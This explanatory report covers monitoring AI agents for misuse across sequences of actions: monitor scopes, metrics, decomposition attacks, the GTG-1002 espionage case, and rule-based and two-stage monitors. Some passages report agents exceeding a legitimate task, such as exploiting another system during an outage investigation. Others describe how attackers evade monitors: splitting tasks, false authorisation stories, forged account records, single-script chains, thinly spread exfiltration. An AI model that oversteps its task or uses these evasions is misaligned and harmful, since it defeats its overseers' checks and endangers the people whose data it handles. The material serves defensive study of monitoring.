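# Detecting misuse of AI agents from sequences of actions

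## What does it mean to monitor a sequence of actions?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can take actions such as searching files, running commands and sending email. Most people use agents for ordinary work such as programming, but some use them to break into computer systems or steal data. Companies that offer agents therefore run monitors, which are separate systems that read what an agent does and flag suspected misuse. The simplest monitor judges one request or one action at a time. But agents work in many small steps, and a step that looks harmless by itself can be part of a theft. Monitoring a sequence of actions means judging the steps together, whether they come from one session, one account over several weeks, or many accounts at once.

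Security software did this long before language models. In 1987 Dorothy Denning published a model of intrusion detection in which software keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour and reports activity that departs from it. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) applied a similar idea to running programs, looking for intrusions in the order of a program's calls to the operating system. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that operators should expect attacks on software built around language models and monitor that software continuously, as security teams already monitor ordinary computers.

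### A coding agent at work

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, gives a harmless example of a sequence of actions. When a programmer types "fix the failing tests", the agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again to check the repair. Running the tests and editing a file are tool calls, which are actions the agent takes outside its own text.

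*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final reply to the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final reply. One instruction from the user can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

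A session is one continuous run of an agent for one user, and a trace is the ordered record of that session. For the programmer above, the trace would contain the instruction, each step with its output, and the agent's final message. Claude Code saves the trace to a file on the user's machine. Each new session starts without the conversation history of earlier ones.

Per-request monitoring here means judging each prompt, reply or tool call separately, even if the network request that carries it also contains the earlier ones. Codex, as Bolin explains, resends the whole conversation every time it queries the model, so the model's provider already receives most of what a session monitor needs, though not always all of it. Codex and Claude Code both replace a long conversation with a summary when it approaches the limit of what the model can read at once. Claude Code can also hand part of a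 job to a subagent, a helper with its own separate conversation, and only a summary of the helper's work returns to the main one. A monitor that reads only the main conversation would miss the helper's tool calls.

### Four scopes

Take an invented case. An agent runs a command that uploads a folder to a server somewhere else.

A monitor whose scope is **one request** reads only that command. The upload could well be a backup, since many thousands of backups look just like it. This scope is adequate when the harm is plain from the request itself. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) accept in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that such a safeguard suffices in principle against an attacker who asks for a harmful capability directly. The safeguard is weak against a decomposition attack, in which the attacker splits a harmful goal into sub-requests that each look harmless.

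With the scope of **one session**, the monitor also reads that ten steps earlier the agent searched the disk for saved passwords and copied them into the folder, which makes the upload look suspicious. The monitor still can't see what the same user did yesterday, because that is in another trace.

A monitor of **one account** keeps evidence from earlier sessions. It might find that the account has made the same kind of upload from nine companies' machines in a month, with each session too short to raise much suspicion. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) defines the defender's task at this scope, as detecting misuse by watching one attacker's stream of queries. This requires the provider to store something between sessions, which not every customer allows. Bolin mentions customers who have chosen "zero data retention", under which OpenAI does not keep their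 data. According to Snowflake, a cloud data company that helped with the design, OpenAI has since introduced Private Safety Processing, which runs automated safety reviews without OpenAI retaining the customer's content.

Now suppose that each of the nine uploads comes from a different account, all opened last week. No account's history reveals much on its own, so only a monitor of **many accounts** can connect the uploads. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that standard monitors score one agent's conversation at a time and so miss evidence that appears only when conversations are combined. Their monitor scores each new conversation, groups it with similar ones from other accounts, and sends the collected evidence to a language model when the group looks suspicious enough. Comparing every new request with all other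 accounts' traffic would take a lot of computation, so the monitor compares it with a short list of group summaries instead of every earlier transcript. Brown and colleagues report negligible added delay for about 99% of traffic.

A wider scope is not always better, because accounts do not correspond one-to-one with people. Sun and colleagues describe two opposite errors. A monitor can split one attacker's requests among several histories, so that none of them looks bad, or it can merge unrelated users' requests into a pattern that looks harmful though nobody intended it. Keeping separate memory for each account makes the first error more likely, and pooling memory across accounts makes the second more likely.

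Account monitors and many-account monitors both keep evidence after a session ends. The common name for this is stateful monitoring.

### What a monitor reads, when it runs and how it scores

Two monitors with the same scope can still behave very differently. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a monitor of a trace by three choices:

- The *view* is the part of the trace that the monitor reads.
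- The *cadence* is the set of points in the trace at which it gives a score.
- The *scoring function* turns what it reads into a suspicion score, on a scale from 1 to 10 in their experiments.

Their definition covers single traces, but it extends easily to the wider scopes if the view may include other sessions.

These choices are largely independent of each other. For example, two of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested both see the whole conversation so far. One runs after every message and rates the intent of all the tasks taken together. The other runs only after the agent's messages and rates only the action the agent is taking at that moment. Describing a monitor as one that "reads the whole session" is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out what the monitor rates.

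A monitor that runs before each tool call takes effect can block the call, while one that reads finished traces overnight can only report what happened. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a setting of the first kind, in which a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Counting blocks adds a very small amount of session memory to a check that runs action by action.

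The scoring function can be a simple count instead of a language model. Forrest and colleagues recorded which system calls followed which, within a short window, while a program ran normally. They then counted the pairings in a new trace that were missing from the record. In their worked example, the normal sequence is open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. If "open" replaces the fourth call, 4 of the 18 pairings that the method checks are new, which gives a score of 22%. Every call in the altered trace also occurs in the normal one, so a monitor that checked calls individually against a list of permitted calls would not detect the change.

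In the terms above, the view was the names and order of the calls, without the values passed to them. The cadence was a single analysis after the fact, and the score was the percentage of mismatches. The method relies on normal behaviour being stable. That was true of the mail program Forrest and colleagues studied most closely, but it is much harder to assume of an agent that does something different for every user. This is probably one reason most recent monitors use a language model, which can take account of what a command is for.

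### Measuring a monitor

Somebody has to set a threshold, the suspicion score at which the monitor raises a flag. If σₜ is the score at message *t* and θ is the threshold, the monitor raises its first flag at the smallest *t* for which σₜ ≥ θ. If no score reaches θ, it raises no flag.

The following counts are invented. A monitor scored 1,020 sessions, 20 of them harmful, and each session is listed under its highest score.

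| Highest suspicion score | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8 to 10 | 12 | 20 |
| 5 to 7 | 6 | 80 |
| 1 to 4 | 2 | 900 |
| Total | 20 | 1,000 |

With the threshold at 8, the monitor flags 32 sessions. *Recall* is the share of harmful sessions that it flags (12 of 20, or 60%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless sessions that it flags (20 of 1,000, or 2%). *Precision* is the share of flagged sessions that are harmful (12 of 32, or about 38%).

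Lowering the threshold to 5 raises recall to 90%, but it also raises the false-positive rate to 10%. Precision falls to about 15%, because only 18 of the 118 sessions the monitor now flags are harmful. Since the same monitor can reach a higher recall just by flagging more sessions, and would reach 100% by flagging all of them, a recall figure is not very informative without the false-positive rate.

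*AUC* summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the monitor gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The table gives 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 such pairs. If we treat each row as a single score, the harmful session ranks higher in 17,160 pairs and ties in 2,520, so the AUC is (17,160 + 1,260) / 20,000, or about 0.92.

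AUC is useful for comparing monitors because it averages over all thresholds, but a company has to pick one threshold and deal with the flags it produces. Pramod and colleagues therefore also report the best recall a monitor achieves with a false-positive rate of at most 10%. For the invented monitor, that recall would be 90%. They avoid F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall, because it depends on the proportion of harmful traces, which is much lower in real traffic than in a benchmark. Precision has the same weakness because it falls with the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful.

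The unit of counting is easy to overlook when comparing published results. Brown and colleagues count a whole attack campaign as caught if their monitor refuses any harmful request in it, and they count false positives per conversation. A rate per tool call would mean something different. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless tool calls, and its errors were independent, about 63% of harmless sessions with a hundred calls would contain at least one false flag.

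Recall also doesn't account for timing, so a flag gets full credit even if it comes after the data has been stolen. Pramod and colleagues add a measure that credits a flag only if it falls within the "harm window", the part of a trace from the agent's first harmful commitment to the execution of the harmful goal.

### Three sources of harm

Suppose a monitor flags a trace in which an agent emails a confidential file to an outside address. This could have happened in at least three ways.

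The user may have told the agent to do it, which is misuse. That user may be an outsider with a stolen password or, in one of Snowflake's examples, an employee who tells an agent to get around required approvals and transfer sensitive files.

Or the user may have asked for something innocent, and a third party planted the instruction in data that the agent read, which is called prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues list it separately from misuse in their catalogue of threats. In their example, an agent searches a mailbox and gets back an email containing an instruction to delete a project folder.

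An agent can also overstep a legitimate task without anyone intending harm. Snowflake describes an agent that goes beyond its approved diagnostics while investigating a service outage and tries to exploit another system. Sometimes the cause is a mistake. An Anthropic engineering post mentions an agent that assumes a shared resource exists only for testing.

The last action in the trace may be identical in all these cases. The cases differ in whether a harmful instruction came from the user's messages, came from a tool's output, or was never given. Anthropic's post recommends blocking the action whatever the cause. But the cause matters a great deal for what happens next, because closing the account of a user whose agent obeyed a planted instruction would punish the victim.

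Sometimes the trace is not enough to establish even whether there was any wrongdoing, because an authorised break-in and a criminal one can consist of the same commands. Snowflake ran its own monitor on about 6,000 sessions from staff whose job is to test the company's systems by attacking them. The monitor at first found potentially risky activity for every user, but it raised no alerts once it took into account what each of them had permission to do. This is a vendor's account of its own product.

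This report covers misuse, in which people direct agents to do harm. It includes prompt injection and overreach only where researchers have tried the same monitoring methods on them. Misuse poses a particular difficulty because the person giving the instructions is the adversary. After a refusal, that person can reword the request, divide the work differently and try again.

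## Why does judging each request alone miss multi-step misuse?

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that had divided a spying operation into tasks Claude Code would carry out. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

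Human operators chose the targets. A program they had built around Claude Code then split each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses, checking logins and extracting data, and handed these to subagents. The program tracked the state of the attack and collected results across many sessions, so a subagent did not need to be told what its results were for. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Humans stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign, according to the summary Anthropic published alongside the full report. One was the move from reconnaissance to active break-in.

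The tasks passed partly because authorised security testers make the same requests. The operators also had a cover story, claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences. Anthropic wrote that each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation".

Anthropic says very little about how it found the group, except that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. Brown and colleagues say the discovery involved stitching together evidence from separate agent sessions, which is more than Anthropic itself says. The linking is clearer in the investigation that followed, when Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. Volume is also evidence that no single request contains. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first published this as "thousands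 of requests per second" and corrected it a day later.) But Anthropic does not say whether the speed triggered detection.

Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of security company Phobos Group, who asked why a model would comply with these attackers 90% of the time when other people cannot get it to. Anthropic published no compliance rate, and its figure of 80 to 90% is the share of the work that the AI did in place of humans. Splitting the attack into separate tasks would also partly answer Tentler, because by Anthropic's account the attackers avoided asking openly for things the model refuses. A more serious problem is that the full report contains no transcripts and no count of accounts or sessions, so outsiders cannot check how innocent each task looked.

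### A formal version of the argument

Let q₁, q₂, …, qₖ be the sub-requests of a decomposition attack. Their answers together achieve the harmful goal, although no single answer does.

We can also say exactly what it means for a sub-request to look harmless. Suppose a monitor reads one message *m* from a session. Let P(*m* | harmful) be the chance of that message if the session is harmful, and P(*m* | harmless) the chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

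L(*m*) = P(*m* | harmful) / P(*m* | harmless)

By Bayes' rule, a monitor that has read a message *m* should multiply its odds that the session is harmful by L(*m*), the probability of *m* in harmful sessions divided by its probability in harmless ones. If *m* is equally common in both, L(*m*) is 1 and the odds don't change.

If L(*m*) is 1 for every message the monitor might read, the monitor will flag the same share of harmful sessions as of harmless ones, whatever rule it follows. Its recall will equal its false-positive rate, and its AUC will be 0.5, the same as guessing. A more capable language model would not help, because the message does not contain the information needed to tell the two kinds of session apart.

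Real messages are rarely perfectly balanced, but similar reasoning gives a limit for them too. If no message is more than *r* times as common in harmful sessions as in harmless ones, a monitor that reads only one message can't have a recall above *r* times its false-positive rate. Any set of messages it flags is also at most *r* times as common in harmful sessions as in harmless ones. With *r* = 3 and a false-positive rate of 1%, recall is at most 3%.

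### What combining steps gains

In a hypothetical example, five kinds of step each appear in 90% of harmful sessions and 30% of harmless ones, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the steps are independent within each group of sessions, the ratios multiply, and a session that contains all five has a ratio of 3⁵ = 243.

| The monitor flags a session if | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
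|---|---:|---:|
| one particular step appears | 90% | 30% |
| any of the five steps appears | over 99.9% | 83% |
| all five steps appear | 59% | 0.24% |

A per-request monitor that treats each of these steps as suspicious would flag 83% of harmless sessions, more than any company could tolerate. If it treats none of them as suspicious, it catches nothing. A monitor that flags a session only after all five steps have occurred catches over half of the harmful sessions with very few false alarms.

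If one session in 10,000 is harmful, a ratio of 243 means that a session with all five steps has only about a 1 in 42 chance of being harmful. That would justify a closer look, but probably not a ban.

The figure of 243 also depends on independence, and real steps are not independent. A harmless user who scans a network is often an administrator or a tester, and that user is much more likely than others to check logins and copy data as well. For dependent steps, the correct calculation is

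L(m₁, …, m₅) = L(m₁) × L(m₂ | m₁) × … × L(m₅ | m₁, …, m₄)

where each factor after the first compares only those sessions that already contain the earlier steps. Suppose that harmless sessions which contain the earlier steps go on to contain the next one 80% of the time, while the figure for harmful sessions stays at 90%. The first step still contributes a factor of 3, but each later one contributes only 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. The total is 3 × 1.125⁴, or about 4.8. About 12% of harmless sessions now contain all five steps. A monitor that multiplied the five ratios as if they were independent would be overconfident by a factor of about 50, and its mistakes would fall mostly on security professionals.

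Dependence between steps can also help the monitor. Suppose two steps each appear in 10% of harmful sessions and 10% of harmless ones, so each has a ratio of 1. In harmless sessions the steps occur independently, so 1% of those sessions contain both, but in harmful sessions they always occur together, so 10% contain both. The pair therefore has a ratio of 10, even though neither step is informative alone. Adding up the suspicion scores of separate messages would miss this, so the monitor has to judge the steps in relation to each other, as with the copied passwords and the upload in the earlier example.

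An attacker who understands this will choose steps with ratios close to 1. Even small ratios build up over a long session, since 58 independent steps with a ratio of 1.1 each have a combined ratio of about 250. But the attacker can also make the steps resemble a common harmless job, which lowers the ratios of later steps, or start a new session, which discards the accumulated evidence unless the monitor keeps it.

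### The first theory and experiments

Researchers described the problem before agents were in wide use. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied filters on a language model's inputs and outputs. Such a filter passes a string if it belongs to a set P of permitted strings, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted one, such as a refusal. Most of the paper is about how hard it is to decide what belongs to P. For instance, they prove that a filter cannot reliably judge the meaning of an output if the user may have told the model to encrypt it.

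Their last argument applies even to a filter that makes no mistakes about individual strings. A forbidden text *w* can often be written as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where the pieces e₁ to eₙ are all permitted and S is the structure that joins them. The user requests each piece in a separate conversation and assembles them elsewhere. The filter correctly passes every piece and never handles *w* at all. Glukhov and colleagues call this a "mosaic prompt". Their illustration is ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, because the individual functions inside such a program can be benign.

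In the theoretical worst case, a model that can give only two different replies could still reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time, if the user may ask anything. Glukhov and colleagues thought that the models of 2023 would struggle to do this reliably.

They also point out an important limit, which is that the user must know the structure S, and sometimes knowing it amounts to already having the answer. For example, a model that outputs single letters gives nothing useful to someone who has to spell out the forbidden text to request it. They therefore conclude that the practical risk needs to be assessed case by case, and they did not measure it experimentally. Agents have weakened this limit. Anthropic found that in the GTG-1002 campaign, the attackers' framework used Claude itself to break the multi-stage attacks into tasks, so the humans did not have to plan every piece.

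#### Combining two safe models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested a version in which the attacker uses two models. They observed that many harmful tasks combine a difficult but innocent part with an easy but malicious one. A strong model will do the difficult part because it is unobjectionable, and a weak model, which seldom refuses, can do the malicious part.

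In their main experiment, they tried to produce working programs with a deliberate security flaw. They had Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, write 100 programming questions with three possible flaws for each, which gave 300 test cases. The strong model solved each question without any mention of a flaw, and the weak model then edited the solution to add one. GPT-4 judged whether the resulting program worked and contained the flaw. The table gives the success rates for four of the weak models.

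| Weak model | Alone, one prompt | Alone, task divided | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus alone scored 0% because it refused. The runs in which a single model did both parts serve as a control. In those runs, dividing the task barely helped Llama 2 70B and lowered the two Mistral models' scores, so the gain came from the strong model's contribution.

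There is no obvious way to split some tasks into parts. For these, Jones and colleagues had the weak model generate three related but harmless tasks, which the strong model solved. The weak model then used those solutions as examples when it attempted the harmful task. On 130 requests for hacking scripts, Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% on its own to 21.5% with help from the stronger Claude 3 Opus.

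The tasks were synthetic, and no security expert checked GPT-4's verdicts. Jones and colleagues did not try very hard to break the strong models' refusals directly, and they concede that a better jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to drop its refusals) might have beaten the combination on some tasks. All of the models are now old, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to 2026, but errors in judging are unlikely to explain the large difference between 3% and 43%.

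The programming experiment is particularly hard to monitor. The company that runs the strong model receives a normal programming question and returns a normal answer. The likelihood ratio is close to 1 for each message and for the whole conversation, because another model, which may be running on the attacker's own computer, makes the harmful edit. Reading whole sessions or pooling activity from all its accounts would not help the company unless the attacker's choice of questions formed a pattern.

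#### Measuring what leaks

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) measured how much forbidden knowledge a user can assemble from permitted answers in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. From a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, they kept the 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a safety filter classified as unsafe. A small model played the attacker and could question a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, only through input and output filters. In each of two rounds, the small model wrote three sub-questions and extracted the useful parts of the replies. After both rounds, it answered the original question.

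Simply counting correct answers would have ignored changes in confidence. So they compared the probability that the attacker gave to the correct answer before the attack (*p*) and after it (*p′*), and defined the leakage as

leakage = p′ × log(p′ / p)

For example, an attacker that goes from a blind guess among four options (25%) to 80% confidence scores about 0.93, using natural logarithms.

The baseline was PAIR, an automated jailbreak in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another model answers it. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, decomposition leaked an average of 0.95 per biology question, against 0.43 for PAIR, and triggered the filters less often, at 0.34 flags per attack against 1.15. With Llama 3.1 8B as the attacker, leakage was 0.59 against 0.28, and decomposition caused only 0.03 flags per attack. An attack usually consisted of six exchanges, so this is roughly one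 flag per 200 exchanges. The chemistry results pointed the same way, although with Mistral the difference in leakage was too small to be statistically reliable. Multiple-choice questions are only a proxy, because answering one correctly takes far less ability than making something dangerous.

Glukhov and colleagues also proved a result about safeguards that treat each answer separately. Suppose a safeguard guarantees that no single answer leaks more than ε on average. Then *k* answers can leak up to

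k × ε + (a term for the dependence between the answers)

The extra term is zero if, for example, the answers are independent once the truth is fixed. Even then, the guarantee weakens with every question the attacker asks.

A company could respond by making ε very small, but honest users would then get fewer real answers. The safeguard that Glukhov and colleagues construct gives the real answer some of the time and an empty reply otherwise. If a company wants total leakage below 1 over 100 questions, with no dependence between the answers, it can allow only 0.01 per answer. If the most revealing question would leak 0.5, the model can give a real answer just 2% of the time, to harmless users as well as attackers. Keeping a running total for each user would in principle withhold fewer answers, because most users would never come near the limit. But the total would be very hard to compute, since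 the company does not know what a given user already believes or is trying to find out.

### Where the argument fails

Everything so far applies only if the attacker can keep each message ordinary. Some goals include a step that almost nobody requests innocently, such as writing a ransom demand to a named hospital. That message has a very high likelihood ratio, so a monitor with no memory can catch it. The attacker may be able to move the step to a weaker model, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but only if that model is good enough to do it. Llama 2 13B usually was not, even when it only had to edit a finished program.

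GTG-1002 is only partly an example of decomposition, because some of the work that Anthropic describes looks bad without any context. For example, the agent collected credentials inside networks it had entered and created a hidden account for later access. Splitting the work into tasks doesn't make steps like these look routine, so the story about defensive testing must have been much of the reason the agent took them. Unlike a well-chosen split, that story includes a factual claim, that the owner of the system has agreed to the test, and a company could ask for evidence of this before the agent takes its first step.

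An agent's actions can also reveal what the user's request concealed. In the chatbot experiments, the attacker used the answers somewhere out of sight, but an agent often carries out the harmful step itself. Suppose a user asks it to "check that these accounts still work". The user does not say whose accounts they are, but the agent has to run a command that names a server, and the output may show that the server belongs to a bank. A monitor that reads this one tool call has better evidence than one that reads only the prompt. Researchers have found prompt classifiers weak against decomposed requests, while a monitor that sees a single agent action has scored well in testing. Both results are consistent with the formal argument, which applies only when the message a monitor reads is about equally common in harmful and harmless sessions.

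Finally, splitting a task does little to hide it if the monitor can read all the parts together. Brown and colleagues had an agent work through hacking exercises as a series of innocent-looking steps in one conversation. A monitor that read the whole conversation caught essentially every such attack at modest false-positive rates. On average, it caught them while the agent was still gaining access to the target. However, the monitor only had to distinguish hacking exercises from ordinary software work, which is easier than distinguishing a criminal's break-in from an authorised one.

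## How does a monitor read a whole session?

A session monitor can reread the whole trace at every step, pick out a few passages, or compare the tool calls with a list of dangerous sequences. The invented trace below illustrates the differences. In it, somebody logs in to a retailer's office agent with a stolen password and makes three requests. The messages are numbered in order.

| Request | Agent's tool call | Tool output |
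|---|---|---|
| 1. Export this year's customers with addresses and phone numbers | 2. Query the customer database and save customers.csv | 3. 48,000 rows saved |
| 4. Compress the file and name it backup-3.zip | 5. Create backup-3.zip from customers.csv | 6. File created |
| 7. Upload backup-3.zip to a server outside the company | 8. Send backup-3.zip to that server | 9. Upload complete |

A per-request monitor that reads only message 8 finds the upload of a backup.

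### Language models that reread the trace

The most direct design has a language model reread the whole trace at every message and rate the intent of all the tasks together. Pramod and colleagues tested this design with models that wrote two or three sentences of reasoning before each score. For most of the models, they averaged the scores from five answers per message.

On the retailer's trace, this monitor would probably give message 1 a low score and message 4 a slightly higher one, because "backup-3" is an odd name for a customer export. It would most likely flag message 7, where the user asks for the upload, although the agent hasn't responded yet and might still refuse. Pramod and colleagues found that most of this monitor's early flags fell on the user message just before the agent's first harmful commitment. The monitor also reacted to harmful content even when no harmful action followed.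 With all but one of the models they tried, it gave the agent's refusals an average score of 8 or more out of 10.

The version that rates only the agent's current action would run at messages 2, 5 and 8. Exporting and compressing a file are ordinary office work, but by message 8 the context shows what backup-3.zip contains, so the upload should get a high score. If the monitor runs before the call takes effect, the data never leaves the company. But a theft spread thinly over many actions may never produce a high score. An agent that pasted 20 customers into each of 2,400 outgoing emails would leak the same 48,000 records, and each email might look only slightly odd.

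Both versions need a model that can find a few relevant lines in a long record, and some models can't. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) lengthened synthetic agent traces from 2 to 64 turns. Two of the seven monitors tested were near-perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. A company therefore has to test its monitor on traces as long as its customers' sessions.

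One response to this problem is to give the scoring model less to read. In the "extract-and-evaluate" design, a first model reads the trace and copies out at least five passages relevant to how suspicious the agent is. A second model reads only those passages and the user's first message, then gives a score from 0 to 100. Pramod and colleagues adapted the method from work by Arike and colleagues, who found that monitors often do better when given less information.

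At message 8, the extractor might quote the database query, the row count, the renaming and the upload, which would show the evaluator the whole theft in a few lines. But if the extractor left out message 5, nothing would connect backup-3.zip to the customer records, and the evaluator would see what looked like an ordinary backup. The evaluator can also miss evidence of innocence. If the user had explained in message 7 that the server belonged to the company's auditors, the evaluator would know this only if the extractor had quoted it.

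### Rules about the order of tool calls

A monitor can also work without a language model, by looking for tool calls that are dangerous in a particular order. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, describes an open-source system that checks each action before the agent carries it out and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. Most of its 170 rules concern single actions, such as deleting system files. A separate component, the chain tracker, keeps a history of the session and compares it with seven ordered patterns. The pattern for data theft is

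read sensitive data → encode it → send it outside

Each step of a pattern specifies a type of action and a text pattern that the command must match. The tracker searches the history for the earliest action that fits the first step, then continues from there to find the second, and never uses one action for two steps. It raises an alert once a set number of steps have matched. Unrelated actions between the steps don't affect the match, so an attacker can't hide a theft just by adding harmless ones. In Yang's example, an agent reads a file of secrets, converts it to another text format and posts it to an outside server. The first two actions score low, and the third triggers a block.

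The retailer's trace would match the three steps at messages 2, 5 and 8, but only if the text patterns cover customer tables and zip files. If the rule required only two matching steps, it would raise an alert at message 5, but also for every employee who compresses an export. The user could avoid the rule by having the agent write one script that performs all three steps, because the tracker would then have only one action to match against them.

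These patterns also do not check whether the data sent is the data the agent read earlier. A developer who reads a password file, compresses some logs and posts the logs to a supplier could complete the chain innocently. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a rule system that tracks which earlier events a piece of data came from, even when the data has passed between agents. Such a rule could block the upload of anything derived from the customer table, whatever the file is called.

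In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to check an action against data from earlier in the session. They replayed recorded runs of a banking agent, some of which contained prompt injections. A rule that flagged every transfer caught 79% of the successful attacks but also flagged 44% of harmless runs. A rule that flagged only transfers to payees absent from earlier account data caught 70% and flagged 24% of harmless runs. There were only 25 harmless runs, but a larger set pooled across models showed the same improvement.

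The more precise rule gave attackers a new way to evade detection, by forging an account record. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line formatted like such a record, 94% of the flagged transfers got past the rule. They then required the payee to come from the result of a lookup the agent itself had made. This stopped the trick completely without lowering detection, although an attacker who controlled the tool being queried could still get through.

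Rules about the order of actions also depend on what the traces record. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval" and ran them on traces of 1,931 successful attacks and on harmless runs. None of the traces contained approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type, and a list of keywords would have given the same result. The rules fired before the final harmful call in 52% of the attacks, at that call in 18%, and never in 30%. They also fired on 29% of the harmless runs.

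*Sapien* (2026) instead describes which sequences are allowed. The agent may make a call only if its calls so far, plus the new one, could begin a permitted sequence. This would stop an upload that nobody had thought to forbid. However, somebody has to describe every legitimate way of doing the job, which is feasible for processing refunds but much less so for general-purpose coding.

#### What the AgentTrust results cover

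Yang reports that AgentTrust gave the correct verdict on 95.0% of 300 test actions. It stopped or questioned 2.3% of the safe actions and let through 5.4% of the actions it should have blocked. On a further 630 actions, it was correct 96.7% of the time, after Yang had added rules for cases in that set that it initially got wrong.

These tests could not measure whether the chain tracker works, because each consisted of a single action and the software cleared the session history between tests, so no chain could form. When Yang switched the tracker off, accuracy stayed at 95.0% and each check became about 1.6 milliseconds faster. Yang acknowledges this gap and plans a set of multi-step tests. AgentTrust is also aimed mainly at agents that do damage by accident, so its single-action results are weak evidence of how well it would detect users who are trying to evade it.

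### A cheap screen and a stronger reviewer

Companies that monitor a lot of traffic often combine two monitors. One uses little compute and screens everything, and the other uses more compute and examines only what the first flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system for tool calls. The first stage outputs yes or no in a single token (a word or part of a word) and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the call, the same model reads the same text again and reasons before deciding. The table gives the error rates on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data.

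| | Harmless calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Synthetic thefts missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also clears some actions that the first stage rightly flagged. It can't catch anything that the first stage let through, so the whole system's recall can't exceed the first stage's. It therefore matters how much of the session the first stage reads. If it read only message 8 of the retailer's trace, it would pass the upload as a backup and the second stage would never run. In Claude Code, both stages read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls from the session.

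Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from what the monitor reads, so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to make a bad decision. It also removes the output of the agent's tools, because that output may contain planted instructions. This deprives the monitor of some evidence. In the retailer example, it would have the query and the upload command but not the line reporting 48,000 rows.

*Agentic Security* (2026) explains that the likelihood ratios from the previous section multiply across two stages if the stages make their mistakes independently, but that the second stage adds nothing if both always fail on the same inputs. It warns that two prompts to one model tend towards the second case. This warning seems too strong given Anthropic's figures. The share of synthetic thefts flagged, divided by the share of harmless calls flagged, is about 12 for the first stage and about 240 for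 both stages together, so the second stage multiplied the ratio by 20 even though it runs on the same model. The calculation is rough because it combines synthetic attacks with real traffic, but letting a model reason before it answers seems to correct many of its quick mistakes.

AgentTrust combines its rules with a language model in the opposite way. The model also judges every action that the rules did *not* block, and AgentTrust applies the more severe of the two verdicts. On the 300 test actions, this cut the share of dangerous actions let through from 5.4% to 0.8%, but raised the share of safe actions stopped or questioned from 2.3% to 9.0%.

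Even a cheap screen can account for most of a monitor's cost, because it reads everything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's filters for dangerous chatbot conversations. The first-stage model is about a third of the size and cost of the second, but it accounts for about 77% of the total cost. If both stages read the same text, these figures imply that about a tenth of conversations reach the second stage, and that the whole system costs a little over 40% as much as running the larger model on everything.

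A probe is a screen that needs even less compute. It is a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the agent's own model instead of its text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier work in which a probe followed by a language model kept most of the language model's performance and used little more compute than the probe alone. Only a company with access to the model's internals can use a probe.

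### The cost of rereading

Suppose a session has 200 messages of 500 tokens each. Reading it once takes 100,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the growing trace at every message reads 500 tokens, then 1,000, then 1,500 and so on, which comes to

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 500 × 20,100 = 10,050,000 tokens

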